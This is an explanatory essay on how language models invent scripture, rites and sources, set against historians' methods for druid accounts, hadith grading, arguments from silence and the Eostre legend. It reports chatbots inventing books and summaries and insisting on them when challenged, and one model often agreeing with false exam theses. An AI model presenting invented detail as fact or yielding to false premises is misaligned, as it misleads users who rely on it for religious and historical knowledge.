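# Confabulated tradition: how language models invent history, scripture and ritual

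## What it means for a language model to invent a tradition

Large language models are computer programs that generate text and run chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People ask them about religion, custom and history, and the answers are often right on well-documented subjects. But the models also produce verses that no scripture contains, rites for which there is no evidence and books that nobody wrote, all in the same confident prose. The usual name for this is hallucination, though some writers prefer confabulation, a more exact term from neurology.

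An early example involves Harold Coward, a Canadian scholar who has written mostly on the religions of India. Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a user asked it about "Harold Coward's idea of dynamic canonicity". ChatGPT described a book about scripture by Coward with that title. No such book exists, but ChatGPT continued to present it as real when the user pressed the point.

Almost every part of the reply was real. Coward exists and did write about scripture. "Canonicity", a text's standing as part of an authoritative collection, is an ordinary term in religious studies, and Brevard Childs (1923–2007) popularised an approach to the Bible that reads the finished canon for what it means to the community that uses it. The question assumed that Coward had the idea. In *A tale of two species*, published in Australian Book Review, a researcher describes the same pattern from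 2023, when ChatGPT recommended a nonexistent paper to a PhD student. ChatGPT had made up the title and the rather well-written abstract, but the supposed authors were people the researcher had published with.

Both cases are now dated. The ChatGPT of 2022 could not search the web, and today's models are far more capable and often look things up before they answer. But they still produce sentences in basically the same way.

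### How a language model produces a sentence

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. The program picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. The probability of a whole passage is therefore a product of many small predictions:

P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

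Here each w is a token, and the vertical bar means "given". The last factor is the probability of the final token given all the earlier ones.

The model acquires these probabilities in two stages. In the first, pretraining, a training program runs the model over an enormous body of text and compares its predictions with the tokens that actually follow. The penalty for each prediction is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the penalty. The formula doesn't depend on whether the text is true, so a forged charter and a genuine one count equally if both are in the training text.

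The second stage, post-training, turns this predictor into an assistant. Developers train it on examples of good answers, then reward the kinds of response that human raters or automated checks prefer. They can reward accurate answers, as well as replies of "I don't know" when the model lacks the answer. The resulting model no longer simply imitates its training text, but it still generates text one token at a time.

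This single process can produce both truth and invention. If a user asks for the first verse of Genesis in the King James translation, the training text contains that verse many thousands of times, so after "the heaven and the" the word "earth" is close to certain. The same user might then ask what worshippers chanted at the pagan temple of Uppsala, in Sweden. The main written source is the German cleric Adam of Bremen, who described the sacrifices there in the 1070s from informants' accounts. Adam mentions the chants, calls them indecent and declines to repeat them. No copy survives, so a model has nothing to reproduce. But its training text includes Old Norse poetry in translation, fantasy novels and modern Pagan liturgy. From these it can produce a stanza in which each word is likely given the words before it, so the stanza will sound right, perhaps better than the real chants would.

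In *ChatGPT makes stuff up* (2023), the philosopher Daniel Little describes asking ChatGPT more than once to summarize his book *Confronting Evil in History*, which came out in October 2022. The model's training text ended in 2021, so it could not have seen the book, but it produced summaries anyway. Little argued that since ChatGPT has no criterion of truth, "all of its sentences are fictional". That goes too far, because a correct quotation of Genesis is correct however a program arrived at it, and developers have since put much work into rewarding accuracy. Still, his test showed clearly that the model would describe a book it had no information about.

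### Confabulation, lying, error and fiction

Some patients with damaged memory, when asked what they did yesterday, may sincerely describe a visit or a journey that never took place. Neurologists call this "confabulation". Applied to language models, the word means plausible invented detail presented as fact without intent to deceive. The comparison is loose, since a model may not have any sincerity, but in both cases there is a gap in what is stored, fluent invention fills it, and nothing signals that anything is missing.

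Lying is different because a liar believes one thing and says another in order to mislead. Philosophers disagree about whether a language model believes anything, but explaining the Coward exchange doesn't require settling that question. Once the conversation contained a detailed description of the book, replies that treated the book as real fitted the conversation best.

Ordinary error is harder to separate from confabulation, but a Jewish custom illustrates the difference. Some Jewish families put an orange on the plate of symbolic foods at the Seder, the ritual meal of Passover. According to a popular story, the custom began when a man shouted at the scholar Susannah Heschel that a woman belongs in a synagogue pulpit as much as an orange belongs on a Seder plate. Heschel, who started the custom in the 1980s as a gesture of solidarity with gay and lesbian Jews, says this never happened.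 A model that repeats the story makes an error that readers can trace to human sources, whereas a model that names a rabbi who blessed the first orange is confabulating, because that detail has no source outside the model's own output.

One answer can contain both faults. In *The Soul Beyond the Algorithm*, Richardson (2026) described asking the latest version of Claude for statements by various religions on artificial intelligence. Claude produced a 300-word paper almost immediately. Richardson, who has a background in interfaith work, found a few of the statements "not quite right" and others simply wrong. This is one person's experience with one request, so it doesn't show how often such errors happen. It does show why the distinction is useful to someone checking the answer, who can correct a garbled church statement from the original but will find no original for an invented one.

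Fiction raises a different problem because it also consists of invented detail. In *Why I Am Not A Musician* (Shaviro, 2024), the critic Steven Shaviro, whom ChatGPT had wrongly described as a musician, quotes ChatGPT's definition of hallucination as content that comes from a model's "extrapolation or creative interpretation of its training data". Shaviro points out that science fiction also extrapolates, and that creative interpretation is arguably the basis of literature. He is right that the definition does not distinguish a hallucination from a short story. The difference is whether the text is presented as fact. A stanza written for a user who asks for a chant in the style of pagan Uppsala is fiction, but the same stanza is confabulation if the user asks what people actually chanted there and the model gives it as the answer.

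### Traditions and the records behind them

A tradition is a practice, text or story, such as the Seder, that a group hands down and regards as inherited. This definition depends only on how the group treats the practice, so a tradition need not be ancient and the group can be wrong about its origin.

Knowledge of a tradition's past depends on the sources. The record for Uppsala is thin, meaning that few independent sources survive. A record is contested when sources exist but scholars or communities disagree about their authenticity or meaning. For example, Sunni and Shia Muslims both transmit reports that Muhammad stopped at a pool called Ghadir Khumm in 632 and declared that whoever had him as *mawla* had Ali as *mawla* too. The Arabic word can mean master, patron or friend. Shia Muslims take the declaration as naming Ali the Prophet's successor, while Sunnis generally take it as a call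 to love and support Ali.

A model may invent details when the record is thin, and when the record is contested, it may present one community's reading as though everyone shared it, even if it has ample material.

### The statuses a claim can have

Five statuses cover most of what people say about inherited practices. The Seder supplies an example of each.

| Status | Meaning | Example from the Seder |
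|---|---|---|
| Attested | At least one identifiable source supports it: a text, an object, an inscription or a documented oral account | Four cups of wine and a child's questions, both in the Mishnah, a rabbinic law collection of about 200 CE |
| Reconstruction | A claim about the past that someone infers from attested evidence by a stated method, and marks as inference | The theory that the rabbis adapted the customs of Greek and Roman banquets |
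| Invented tradition | A recent practice that presents itself as old | A church supper that follows the modern Seder service and bills it as the meal Jesus ate |
| Open invention | New scripture, story or ritual that its makers present as new | The orange, when Heschel introduced it |
| Living practice | What a community does now, whatever its age | Whatever a family does at its table this spring |

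The third term comes from *The Invention of Tradition* (1983), edited by the historians Eric Hobsbawm and Terence Ranger. The church supper qualifies as an invented tradition because most historians think the rabbis developed the Seder service after the Romans destroyed the Jerusalem Temple in 70 CE, some forty years after Jesus died. Whether the Last Supper was an earlier kind of Passover meal is a separate, long-running dispute.

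One practice can hold several of these statuses at once. The orange began as an open invention. It is also attested, since Heschel has published an account of how it started, and it is a living practice in many homes. To someone who grew up with it, it is simply a tradition. If a host told guests that the custom came from medieval Spain, it would also become an invented tradition, at least at that table. So the question "is it authentic?" rarely has a single answer, and a reply that gives only one correct status may still mislead.

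Believers and historians sometimes disagree about how old a tradition is. A historian dates the four cups of the Passover seder from the earliest text that mentions them. An Orthodox Jew may hold that the Mishnah recorded a much older teaching, because rabbinic doctrine traces the oral law to Moses at Sinai. They agree about what the Mishnah contains but disagree about whether the teaching is older, which a written source cannot easily settle. A model can report where they agree and where they differ without taking a side.

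A rite that a model confabulates has none of the five statuses. No community performs it, no source attests it, and no scholar has inferred it from evidence. It resembles an attested practice only in how the model presents it. But if a reader took up the rite and taught it to others as ancient, it would become an invented tradition in Hobsbawm and Ranger's sense, one that originated with a chatbot.

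### How many people ask

ChatGPT received 70 million requests about religion a week in the year from September 2025, according to an OpenAI analysis released in October 2026 and reported in The Christian Post's *ChatGPT gets 70M requests about religion weekly* (2026). About 45% of these requests concerned Islam, 34% Christianity, 4% Hinduism, 2% Judaism and 1% Buddhism. Requests about Islam rose around Ramadan and Eid al-Adha, and those about Christianity rose around Easter.

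Religious requests are a small part of ChatGPT's use. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* reports more than a billion users, so there is at most one religious request a week for every fourteen users. Other data suggest a larger share for chatbots in general. *Will chatbots supplant the advice of imams and priests*, an article from The Economist, cites a finding by CEFE AI, a research initiative of several faith-based universities, that religious queries made up roughly 5% of a public data set of millions of chatbot conversations. The two figures measure different things, but neither is negligible.

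The kind of request matters more here than the total, because many requests are for things a model can make up, such as what a verse says, what a commentator wrote or how a festival began. The Christian Post reports that 22 million requests a week were about studying religious texts and another 16 million were about understanding practices and holidays. Nearly half of the messages on Christianity concerned Bible passages, which works out at about 12 million a week. If, purely for illustration, one in a hundred answers about religious texts contained an invented verse or commentary, there would be 220,000 such answers a week. The true rate varies with the model and the scripture.

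There also isn't always someone available to check the answer. *Millions turn to AI chatbots for spiritual guidance and confession*, an Ars Technica article of September 2025, cites a New York Times report that an app called Bible Chat had passed 30 million downloads. One Ohio woman told the Times that she asked ChatGPT and a Bible app spiritual questions because nobody wants to disturb a pastor at three in the morning. Her reason is sensible, but it means that the person most likely to spot a false verse isn't there to check the answer.

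Christian Today's *Half of Christian questions on ChatGPT are attempts to understand the Bible* quotes OpenAI as saying that AI should not become "an arbiter of religious truth", and most people of any faith would probably agree. But whether a sentence appears in the Quran, or whether anyone put an orange on a Seder plate before 1980, is a question about the historical record, and a chatbot that takes such questions has to answer them correctly or admit that it cannot.

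The traditions with the thinnest records hardly show up in these figures. The five religions that OpenAI listed account for 86% of the requests. The remaining 14%, nearly ten million a week, must include every smaller religion and perhaps also questions about religion in general. In *OpenAI’s Religion Report But No Breakdown for Pagan Requests*, written for the Pagan news site The Wild Hunt, Tejeda y Moreno (2026) asked how OpenAI recognizes and counts requests about the practices of minority faiths. Many modern Pagans look back to religions like that of Uppsala, for which a model has the least source material and an invented chant is hardest to catch. OpenAI's breakdown does not show how often they ask ChatGPT about these religions.

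## Attested practice and the limits of the record

A claim about a tradition is attested only if another person can find and check the source that supports it. The source must contain the claim itself, not just make it plausible. Adam of Bremen, for example, attests the chanting at Uppsala but none of the words.

Attestation applies to individual claims, so the surviving sources may record a rite's sacrifice but not its prayers. An attested claim can still be false, because sources can be wrong. To judge how far to trust a source, historians routinely ask who wrote it and when, how close the author was to the events, whether the witnesses are independent or one copied another, what the author stood to gain, and how the text survived.

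### The druids, seen from outside

The druids were the priests and learned men of ancient Gaul (roughly modern France) and Britain. They left no writings, so almost all the evidence comes from Greek and Roman outsiders. The two best-known accounts are by Julius Caesar, who conquered Gaul in the 50s BCE, and Pliny the Elder, a Roman officer and encyclopedist who finished his *Natural History* around 77 CE.

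Caesar, in *Gallic War*, describes the druids and the knights as the two orders of Gauls with any rank. The druids conducted sacrifices, judged disputes over murder, inheritance and boundaries, and could ban anyone who defied them from the rites. They paid no taxes and did not have to fight. They taught that souls pass from one body to another after death. Gauls who were seriously ill or facing battle would have druids sacrifice human victims for them. This is strong evidence on authorship and date, because Caesar wrote it himself about a country where he spent most of a decade.

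It is less certain how close Caesar got to the druids. He writes that their pupils "are said" to learn a great number of verses, and that some stay in training for twenty years. The institution "is supposed" to have come from Britain. When he gives two reasons why the druids refused to write their teachings down, he uses the words "seem to me" to show that he is guessing. A summary that leaves these phrases out presents hearsay and guesses as things Caesar observed.

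Three other ancient writers, Diodorus, Strabo and Ammianus Marcellinus, give closely matching accounts of the druids. All three divide the Gauls' religious specialists into bards, druids and seers. But scholars have long thought that they drew on one earlier author, the Greek polymath Posidonius, whose work is lost. If so, the three count as a single witness. Scholars dispute whether Caesar copied Posidonius too. Creer (2023), in *The Suppression of the Druids in Caesar's Gallic War*, argues that Caesar relied mainly on his own experience, because most of his description appears nowhere else. Creer also notes that, of the surviving writers on the druids, only Caesar certainly went to Gaul. That makes him an independent witness, but no other source confirms details such as the yearly assembly in the territory of the Carnutes.

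One of Cicero's dialogues provides a useful check, because a speaker in it recalls meeting a druid, Diviciacus of the Aedui. Caesar also knew Diviciacus and praised him as the Gaul he trusted most, but never called him a druid. Caesar mentions no individual druids in the book.

Some historians explain this gap by arguing that the druids no longer mattered politically by Caesar's day, or that he made up much of what he wrote about them. Creer thinks he deliberately left them out of the story to make the Gauls near Roman territory look tamer than they were, while exaggerating the ferocity of the Germans and Britons to justify further campaigns. Anyone who accepts this has to explain why he then described the druids as so powerful in book 6. The archaeologist Miranda Aldhouse-Green, who trusts Caesar more, points out that other Roman officers were also reporting on Gaul, so he was unlikely to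 have invented an entire social class. Her argument is better evidence that the druids existed than that any particular detail about them is accurate.

Pliny's evidence is thinner, and he is the only source for the most famous druidic rite. In Mitchell's translation (*Celts*, 2023), a priest in a white robe climbs an oak on the sixth day of the moon and uses a golden sickle to cut mistletoe, which is caught in a white cloak. The druids then sacrifice two white bulls and pray that the god will make his gift favourable to those who received it. They believed that a drink made from the mistletoe would make barren animals fertile and counteract any poison.

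Pliny does not name an informant for the mistletoe rite or say that he saw it, though he does say that he had examined one of the druids' magical "eggs" himself. He describes the rite in the present tense, but he also writes that the emperor Tiberius, who died in 37 CE, did away with the druids of Gaul, so the rite may already have ended by the time he wrote. He was also hostile to the druids. As Mitchell explains, he treated their magic as fraud and opposed writers who admired them as wise barbarians.

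Translation has also added small problems. The Latin gives the sixth day of the moon, but a Victorian translation that still circulates online gives the fifth. Most translators take "all-healing" as the druids' name for the mistletoe, but Mitchell takes it as their name for the moon.

The table shows what these sources support.

| Claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Druids existed in Gaul in Caesar's time | Caesar, Cicero and the writers who used Posidonius | Well attested |
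| Their pupils memorised a large body of verse | Caesar, from hearsay | Attested, at second hand |
| The words of any of those verses | None | Unattested |
| A priest cut mistletoe from an oak with a golden sickle | Pliny alone | Attested once, informant unknown |
| The sickle was really gilded bronze | Inference, since gold is too soft to cut well | Reconstruction |
| The words of the mistletoe prayer | None, as Pliny gives only its purpose | Unattested |
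| Druids performed the mistletoe rite in Britain | None, as Pliny was describing Gaul | Unattested |

The prayers in modern druidic ceremonies are therefore recent compositions. The historian Ronald Hutton is even stricter about the ancient evidence. He wrote that the druids may have been the most prominent religious specialists of their societies, and "that is all we can say with reasonable certainty" (quoted in Hirst 2011, *Blood & Mistletoe, By Ronald Hutton*). According to The Independent's *Blood and Mistletoe*, he reasons that the classical accounts may be wildly inaccurate or accurate in every detail, and nobody can tell which without knowing their sources. That seems right about beliefs and rites, but Caesar and Cicero together make a better case for the existence of a learned priesthood than he allows.

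### Hadith criticism

Unlike Pliny, early Muslim scholars made a rule of naming their informants. A hadith is a report of something that Muhammad said, did or tacitly approved. *IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues, 2026) divides it into its two traditional parts, the *isnad* (the chain of people who passed the report on) and the *matn* (the text itself).

The first hadith in the collection of al-Bukhari, who died in 870, has a matn, or text, that begins with the statement that actions are judged by intentions. Its isnad, or chain of transmission, runs back from al-Humaydi through Sufyan, Yahya ibn Sa'id, Muhammad ibn Ibrahim and Alqama to the caliph Umar, who said that he heard it from Muhammad.

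A hadith critic checks a chain of narrators one link at a time. Biographical dictionaries record when narrators lived, where they travelled and who taught them, so the critic can see whether two people could have met. The critic also asks whether each narrator was honest and remembered accurately. The critic then compares the text with other versions, because a text that contradicts more reliable reports is suspect even if its chain looks sound.

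Sunni scholars sort hadith reports into four main grades. A *sahih* (authentic) report passes every test. A *hasan* (good) report falls slightly short, usually because a narrator's memory was less exact. A *da'if* (weak) report fails at least one test, for instance because the chain has a gap. A *mawdu'* report is a fabrication. Unlike a fabricated report, a weak one may be genuine, since the critic has only failed to establish that it is. Shia scholars use other collections and have their own views about which narrators to trust.

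Academic historians disagree about how well this system worked. Ignaz Goldziher argued in 1890 that many hadiths grew out of political and legal quarrels long after Muhammad died in 632. Joseph Schacht went further in *The Origins of Muhammadan Jurisprudence* (1950), arguing that chains tended to grow backwards as people attributed a later jurist's opinion first to an older authority, then to one of Muhammad's companions, and finally to Muhammad himself. He also pointed to the "common link", the narrator from whom the surviving chains fan out. In Bukhari's first hadith this is Yahya ibn Sa'id, who died around 760. Many people passed the saying on from Yahya, but only a single line of narrators connects him to Umar. By Schacht's reasoning, Yahya or someone using his name began circulating the saying roughly a century after Muhammad's death.

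Defenders reply that a common link may simply be the first person who taught the report to large classes. Nabia Abbott and Muhammad Mustafa Azami gathered evidence that Muslims were writing hadiths down early, which left less room for invention. Harald Motzki compared the chains and the wording together. If versions that share a branch of the chain also share distinctive phrases, people probably did transmit the text along that branch. He used such methods to trace some traditions back to the first Islamic century (622–719), earlier than Schacht had thought possible.

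Motzki's comparisons are strong evidence against the idea that forgers invented the chains wholesale. But they usually let a historian trace a report back only to the common link or a little earlier, and rarely to Muhammad himself. Many believers and academic historians can agree about every name in a chain and still disagree about the earliest link, because Sunni doctrine holds that Muhammad's companions were all trustworthy narrators. Historians do not assume this, so they treat that link's reliability as an open question.

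Language models can often give the accepted grade of a hadith, but it's unclear whether they can judge its authenticity themselves. Abdelaal and colleagues asked 26 models to grade about a thousand texts. The best, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, was right 82.9% of the time, compared with at least 95.8% on the other hadith tasks. The researchers removed the isnad, or chain of transmitters, from every text, so no model could check it. They also used Arabic poetry for the "fabricated" items, and a poem is presumably much easier to spot than a skilful forgery. If poems made up a quarter of the questions and Gemini recognised every one, it graded only about 77% of the real hadiths correctly.

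### The argument from silence

Schacht also relied on what his sources left out. If jurists argued over a question and nobody quoted a hadith that would have settled it, he concluded that the hadith did not yet exist. Historians often reason this way about rites and customs, and the argument has four premises:

1. No surviving source mentions the practice.
2. If the practice had existed, some author would have known about it.
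3. That author would have written about it.
4. The text would have survived, and modern scholars would have found it.

The conclusion is that the practice probably did not exist. Premise 1 is often the easiest to check, and the other three cause most of the problems. Charles-Victor Langlois and Charles Seignobos were wary of the argument for this reason in their 1898 manual of historical method. They wanted evidence that the author had set out to record every fact of the kind in question.

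Bayes' theorem gives a way to calculate how much silence should count. Let p be the probability that the practice existed, as judged before considering the silence. Let r be the chance that a real practice would have left a record that survives today. If nobody records practices that never existed, then:

P(existed | silence) = p(1 − r) / (1 − pr)

The fraction is the chance that the practice existed and left no record, divided by the total chance of there being no record, whether or not the practice existed.

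Suppose p is 0.5. If a real practice had only a 10% chance of leaving a record, finding no record lowers the probability that the practice was real only slightly, to 0.45/0.95, or about 0.47. If it had a 90% chance, finding no record lowers the probability to 0.05/0.55, or about 0.09.

It is easy to overestimate r because premises 2 to 4 all have to hold. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a literate author knew of a village rite, a 50% chance that this author described it, and a 25% chance that the description survived. Each figure sounds reasonable, but r is only 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.1.

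Premise 3 fails for Caesar, who never mentions that the Gauls displayed the heads of their enemies. Strabo, citing Posidonius, writes that they hung the heads from their horses' bridles, and archaeologists have found embalmed heads in southern France. As Creer points out, shrines in northern Gaul also had head-sized niches and were in use until the conquest, so Caesar can hardly have missed the custom. A historian who had only *Gallic War* would be wrong to conclude from Caesar's omission that the custom didn't exist.

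Motzki objected to Schacht's use of silence on similar grounds. Jurists did not necessarily quote every hadith they knew, and much early legal writing is lost, so r, the chance that an existing hadith would appear in the surviving texts, may have been far lower than Schacht assumed.

A low r does not make an invented detail likely, because the answer also depends on p. An even chance might suit a general claim, such as that druids sang at funerals, but a particular stanza that a model composes has almost no chance of matching a lost original. Even if that chance were one in a thousand before anyone looked for evidence, which is generous, and r were 0.1, finding no evidence would lower it to about 0.0009.

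### Oral tradition as evidence

The druids' verses were unwritten and are now unattested, but an unwritten tradition can still be attested. Priests in India passed on the hymns of the Rigveda from memory for many centuries before anyone wrote them down, and the hymns survive. An oral account counts as attestation once somebody has documented it, ideally with the speaker, place and date.

The Belgian historian Jan Vansina made the classic case for using oral traditions as historical evidence, first in a French book of 1961 and later in *Oral Tradition as History* (1985). He worked on Central Africa, where written sources for earlier centuries are scarce. Much like a hadith critic, he treated a tradition as a chain of testimony, and he argued that historians should ask who told it to whom, on what occasions, and what the tellers gained from it. Some societies trained specialist reciters and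 punished mistakes, and verse tends to keep its wording better than prose. Historians can trust a tradition more if groups that had little contact tell the same story, or if archaeology supports it.

The main objection is that people adjust traditions to suit the present. Jack Goody and Ian Watt gave an example in 1963 from Gonja, a state in what is now northern Ghana. Around the beginning of the twentieth century, British officials recorded a story that the founder, Jakpa, had seven sons, who each ruled one of the state's seven divisions. Sixty years later, two of the divisions had disappeared, and in the story Jakpa had only five sons. Critics also raised other problems. Luc de Heusch interpreted some Central African traditions as myth, though historians had used them as sources. David Henige showed that royal genealogies can stretch or shrink, and that storytellers pass on material from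 books as inherited knowledge.

Vansina accepted that traditions change to fit the society that tells them, but he argued that the fit is never complete, because traditions also keep details that no longer serve anyone. The Gonja case supports him in that Goody and Watt could detect the change only because somebody had documented the earlier version. Both versions are attested, and the older one is good evidence of how Gonja was divided around 1900 but weak evidence of how many sons Jakpa had.

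Rarely documented customs are also harder for a model to learn. *Through the Prism of Culture* (Chhikara, Kumar and Chakraborty, 2025) tested five models, all now old, on twelve cases from India's "little traditions", local customs that are passed on mainly by word of mouth and that, according to the paper, scholars have largely neglected. The best model got five of the twelve right. In one case, a mechanic in a village in Uttar Pradesh wanted to marry a woman of his own caste from the same village. All five models approved, although local custom forbids marriage within the village. Their answers reflected the widely documented rules about caste and clan but not the local one. The test was very small, and the researchers had to rely partly on older studies to decide which answers were right.

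### How language models handle sources

Recent models recall far more historical facts than earlier ones, but they can still misjudge a source. In *Lost in Historical Time*, Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on the Polish school-leaving history exams from 2023 to 2025. Every model scored at or above the 94th centile of human candidates. The hardest question for them presented two passages from a chronicle and asked which described the later events. Six of the eight models failed it in all three attempts, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 avoided the mistake.

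According to Trzoss and colleagues, the six models worked out an order by comparing the contents of the passages, without considering the author's situation. They treated the chronicle as a set of facts, whereas a historian would treat it as a document that someone wrote at a particular time. This is the same mistake as reading Caesar's "are said" as "are". Candidates did have to justify their answers from the two passages, though, so some of the failures may have been ordinary errors about dates.

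The essays suggest that some models also accept false premises too readily. Some topics contained a thesis that the examiners expected candidates to dispute, at least in part, such as the claim that wars with Turkey did the most to cause Poland's decline in the seventeenth century. GPT-5.4 agreed with such theses in two-thirds of its attempts, while three of the other models did so in only 11%. The marking scheme barely penalised this, with essays that argued the wrong side averaging 14.68 out of 15 and those that argued the right side averaging 14.69. A high exam mark is therefore weak evidence that a model will challenge a false premise.

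Sometimes the sources do not settle a question, and a good answer has to acknowledge that. *When Names Cross Scripts* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) tested whether models could do this with people from the Mongol world, whose names appear in many languages and scripts. Models were given two names and asked whether they belonged to the same person, with "same", "different" and "ambiguous" as the possible answers. The task is harder than matching spellings, because one ruler's name can look completely different in two records, and two different people both appear as Oghul Qaimish.

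Given only the names, most of the models abstained. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered "ambiguous" for 103 of 108 pairs and was right about the other five. The researchers then added short descriptions based on historical sources, with details such as dates, relatives and offices. With these, Sol was right about 107 pairs and abstained on one. For five pairs of different people with identical names, the descriptions raised the five models' combined score from 0 to 24 correct answers out of 25, and the remaining answer was an abstention.

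By contrast, Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download, never abstained, and it merged 13 pairs of different people even with the descriptions. In ten of these cases it had answered correctly when it saw the descriptions without the names, so adding the names made it worse. The same thing could easily happen with rites if a model attributes one festival's customs to another with the same name.

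Chen and Zhang also distinguish "ambiguous" from "no such person", since both people in a pair may be well documented even though the evidence at hand does not show whether they are the same. The distinction is just as useful for the druids. No druidic prayer survives, but this gap in the evidence does not show that the druids had no prayers, and Pliny indicates that they did. However, the benchmark tests only whether models recognise insufficient evidence, not whether they would reject a person who never existed, which they need to do when a user asks about an invented saint or god.

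The test of insufficient evidence was also easy. It used ten further pairs from cases that scholars have not resolved, and the instructions told the models this. All five models answered "ambiguous" every time. In another part of the experiment, the researchers attached descriptions of the wrong people and told the models about the mismatch. OpenAI's three models mostly abstained. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash still chose "same" or "different" for at least 93% of the pairs, and it was right about half the time.

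## Scholarly reconstruction from incomplete evidence

Historians usually go beyond what their sources contain. A reconstruction has to be based on attested evidence, reached by a method that other people can follow and criticise, and visibly marked as inference with a word such as "probably". The druids' gilded bronze sickle, for example, is a reconstruction based on Pliny's golden sickle and the known softness of gold.

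A claim with no attested evidence behind it is only speculation, even if its author labels it honestly. If the author doesn't give the method, readers can't tell a careful inference from a hunch. The label is easier to lose than the evidence or the method, because deleting one word, such as "perhaps", is enough to remove it. No ancient author wrote that the druids cut mistletoe with a gilded bronze sickle, but without a label the claim reads as if one did.

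A reconstruction can meet all three conditions and still be wrong. The conditions just make it possible for someone else to find the mistake.

### The asterisk and the brackets

Linguists put an asterisk before a word form that no surviving text contains. They reconstruct these forms by comparing related languages. Old English has *brēad*, *dēaþ* and *ēast* for bread, death and east. Old High German, the German of about 750 to 1050, has *brōt*, *tōd* and *ōst-*, and Old Norse has *brauð*, *dauði* and *austr*. The vowels correspond in the same way each time, so linguists infer that the three languages inherited these words from a common ancestor, Proto-Germanic, and that the vowel there was *au*. The word for east therefore began with \*aust-.

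This method is strong because the same correspondence has to hold across many words. But it recovers the sound of a word better than its meaning, and it cannot show what the speakers believed. In 1868 the German linguist August Schleicher invented a fable about a sheep and some horses and published it in reconstructed Proto-Indo-European, the ancestor of most European languages and many in South Asia. When Hermann Hirt rewrote the fable in 1939 with newer reconstructions, it looked like a different language.

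Editors of inscriptions and papyri use the Leiden conventions, which scholars agreed on in that city in 1931. Round brackets enclose letters the editor adds to complete an abbreviation, and square brackets enclose lost letters the editor has restored. An editor would print the start of the inscription on the Pantheon in Rome as "M(arcus) Agrippa". If the first three letters of "Agrippa" had broken off, the editor would print "[Agr]ippa", or "[...]ippa" if nobody could work out the missing letters.

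Readers can still overlook these marks. The historian Ernst Badian warned in 1989 against "history from square brackets", meaning arguments that rest on words a modern editor has supplied.

### Eostre, Ostara and the Easter hare

Many websites explain the Easter Bunny as the companion of a pagan fertility goddess called Eostre or Ostara. Very little of this is attested, and the rest developed from scholars' inferences.

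The only early source for Eostre is Bede, a monk in Northumbria who finished *The Reckoning of Time* in 725. In a chapter on the old English calendar, he writes that April, or Eosturmonath, was once "called after a goddess of theirs named Eostre", and that pagans held feasts for her that month. He adds that English Christians by his time used her name for the Easter season. He gives no other details. A folklorist explains in the Library of Congress's *On the Bunny Trail* (2016) that Bede does not connect her with hares, fertility or rebirth.

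Scholars disagree about whether to believe Bede. The last pagan English kingdom, on the Isle of Wight, fell in 686, when he was a boy, so people who had seen pagan worship were still alive in his lifetime. Kiwi Hellenist's *Easter and paganism* (2018) gives him the benefit of the doubt, because he generally reported what he knew reliably and assuming he was dishonest would be tendentious. But Bede could have been honest and mistaken. He names no informant, and he may have guessed that an odd month name came from a goddess's name. The same chapter explains Solmonath, the name for February, as the month of cakes, although *sol* elsewhere in Old English means mud.

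An article from The Conversation, *Easter eggs, hares, lamb and the return of warmth and sunshine*, argues that Eostre must have been important, since the English gave her name to the festival instead of adopting the Latin *Pascha*. But Easter usually falls in April, and converts may simply have named the feast after the month. Philip Shaw wrote in a 2011 book that people in Kent may well have worshipped a local goddess called Eostre, but that a goddess shared by all the Germanic peoples was unlikely.

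Jacob Grimm, the linguist and folklorist, proposed the goddess Ostara in *Deutsche Mythologie* in 1835. Besides Bede, his evidence was that speakers of Old High German called Easter *ôstarâ* and that Charlemagne's biographer Einhard recorded *Ostarmanoth* as a name for April. Grimm concluded that Ostara, like Eostre, "must in the heathen religion have denoted a higher being" whose worship was too well rooted for missionaries to remove the name. His argument meets the three conditions for a reconstruction, since it has attested words, a comparative method and the phrase "must have", although "must" was stronger than his evidence justified.

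A simpler explanation for the German word is that English missionaries, who converted much of Germany, could have brought their own name for Easter with them. If they did, the German word is not independent evidence, just as three accounts of the druids count as one source if they all come from Posidonius.

In 1958, long after Grimm's death, archaeologists in the Rhineland found Roman-era dedications to the *matronae Austriahenae*, a group of mother goddesses whose name also comes from the root for east. A reader with a background in ancient Germanic studies complained that the Library of Congress post had left these goddesses out, and argued that Eostre's name descends from that of a much older Indo-European dawn goddess. The folklorist replied that, according to Shaw, the names Eostre and Austriahenae may have developed separately, each referring to somewhere east of the worshippers. The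 dedications make a goddess with a name like Eostre's somewhat more plausible, but they don't attest Ostara or a spring festival.

The Easter hare has a separate history. In 1682 the German physician Georg Franck von Franckenau described children searching the garden for eggs that a hare had supposedly laid, but he did not mention a goddess. In 1874 the scholar Adolf Holtzmann admitted that he could not explain the hare, but suggested that it was "probably" Ostara's sacred animal, because a statue of the Celtic goddess Abnoba includes a hare. He also remarked that the hare must once have been a bird, since it lays eggs.

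*Ostara and the Hare* (2016), written by the same folklorist for the Library of Congress, traces what happened next. K. A. Oberle, who wanted to show that paganism had survived in Christian Germany, seems to have taken Holtzmann's remark literally. He wrote in 1883 that the hare "seems" to have been a bird, which the goddess turned into a four-footed animal. H. Krebs translated this for the English journal *Folk-Lore* that year, calling it "a probable answer" and citing Oberle's page. In 1889 the journal *American Notes and Queries* printed the story without the "seems" or a source. *Popular Science Monthly* kept the "seems" in 1896 but presented the story as a folk belief. By 1900, seventeen years after Oberle first told the story, a Michigan newspaper was calling it "one of the oldest in mythology".

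Later writers added to the story. An Ohio newspaper suggested in 1922 that the bird was a swallow and said Ostara had given it fur so it could cross the frozen north. Some modern debunkers have made the opposite mistake. One website claimed that the story did not exist before 1987, about a century too late. Both errors are online, so a language model could have learned either from its training text.

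| Date | Step | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 725 | Bede reports feasts for Eostre in April | Attested once, informant unknown |
| 1682 | Franckenau describes a hare that lays Easter eggs | Attested custom, with no goddess |
| 1835 | Grimm infers a German goddess, Ostara | Reconstruction |
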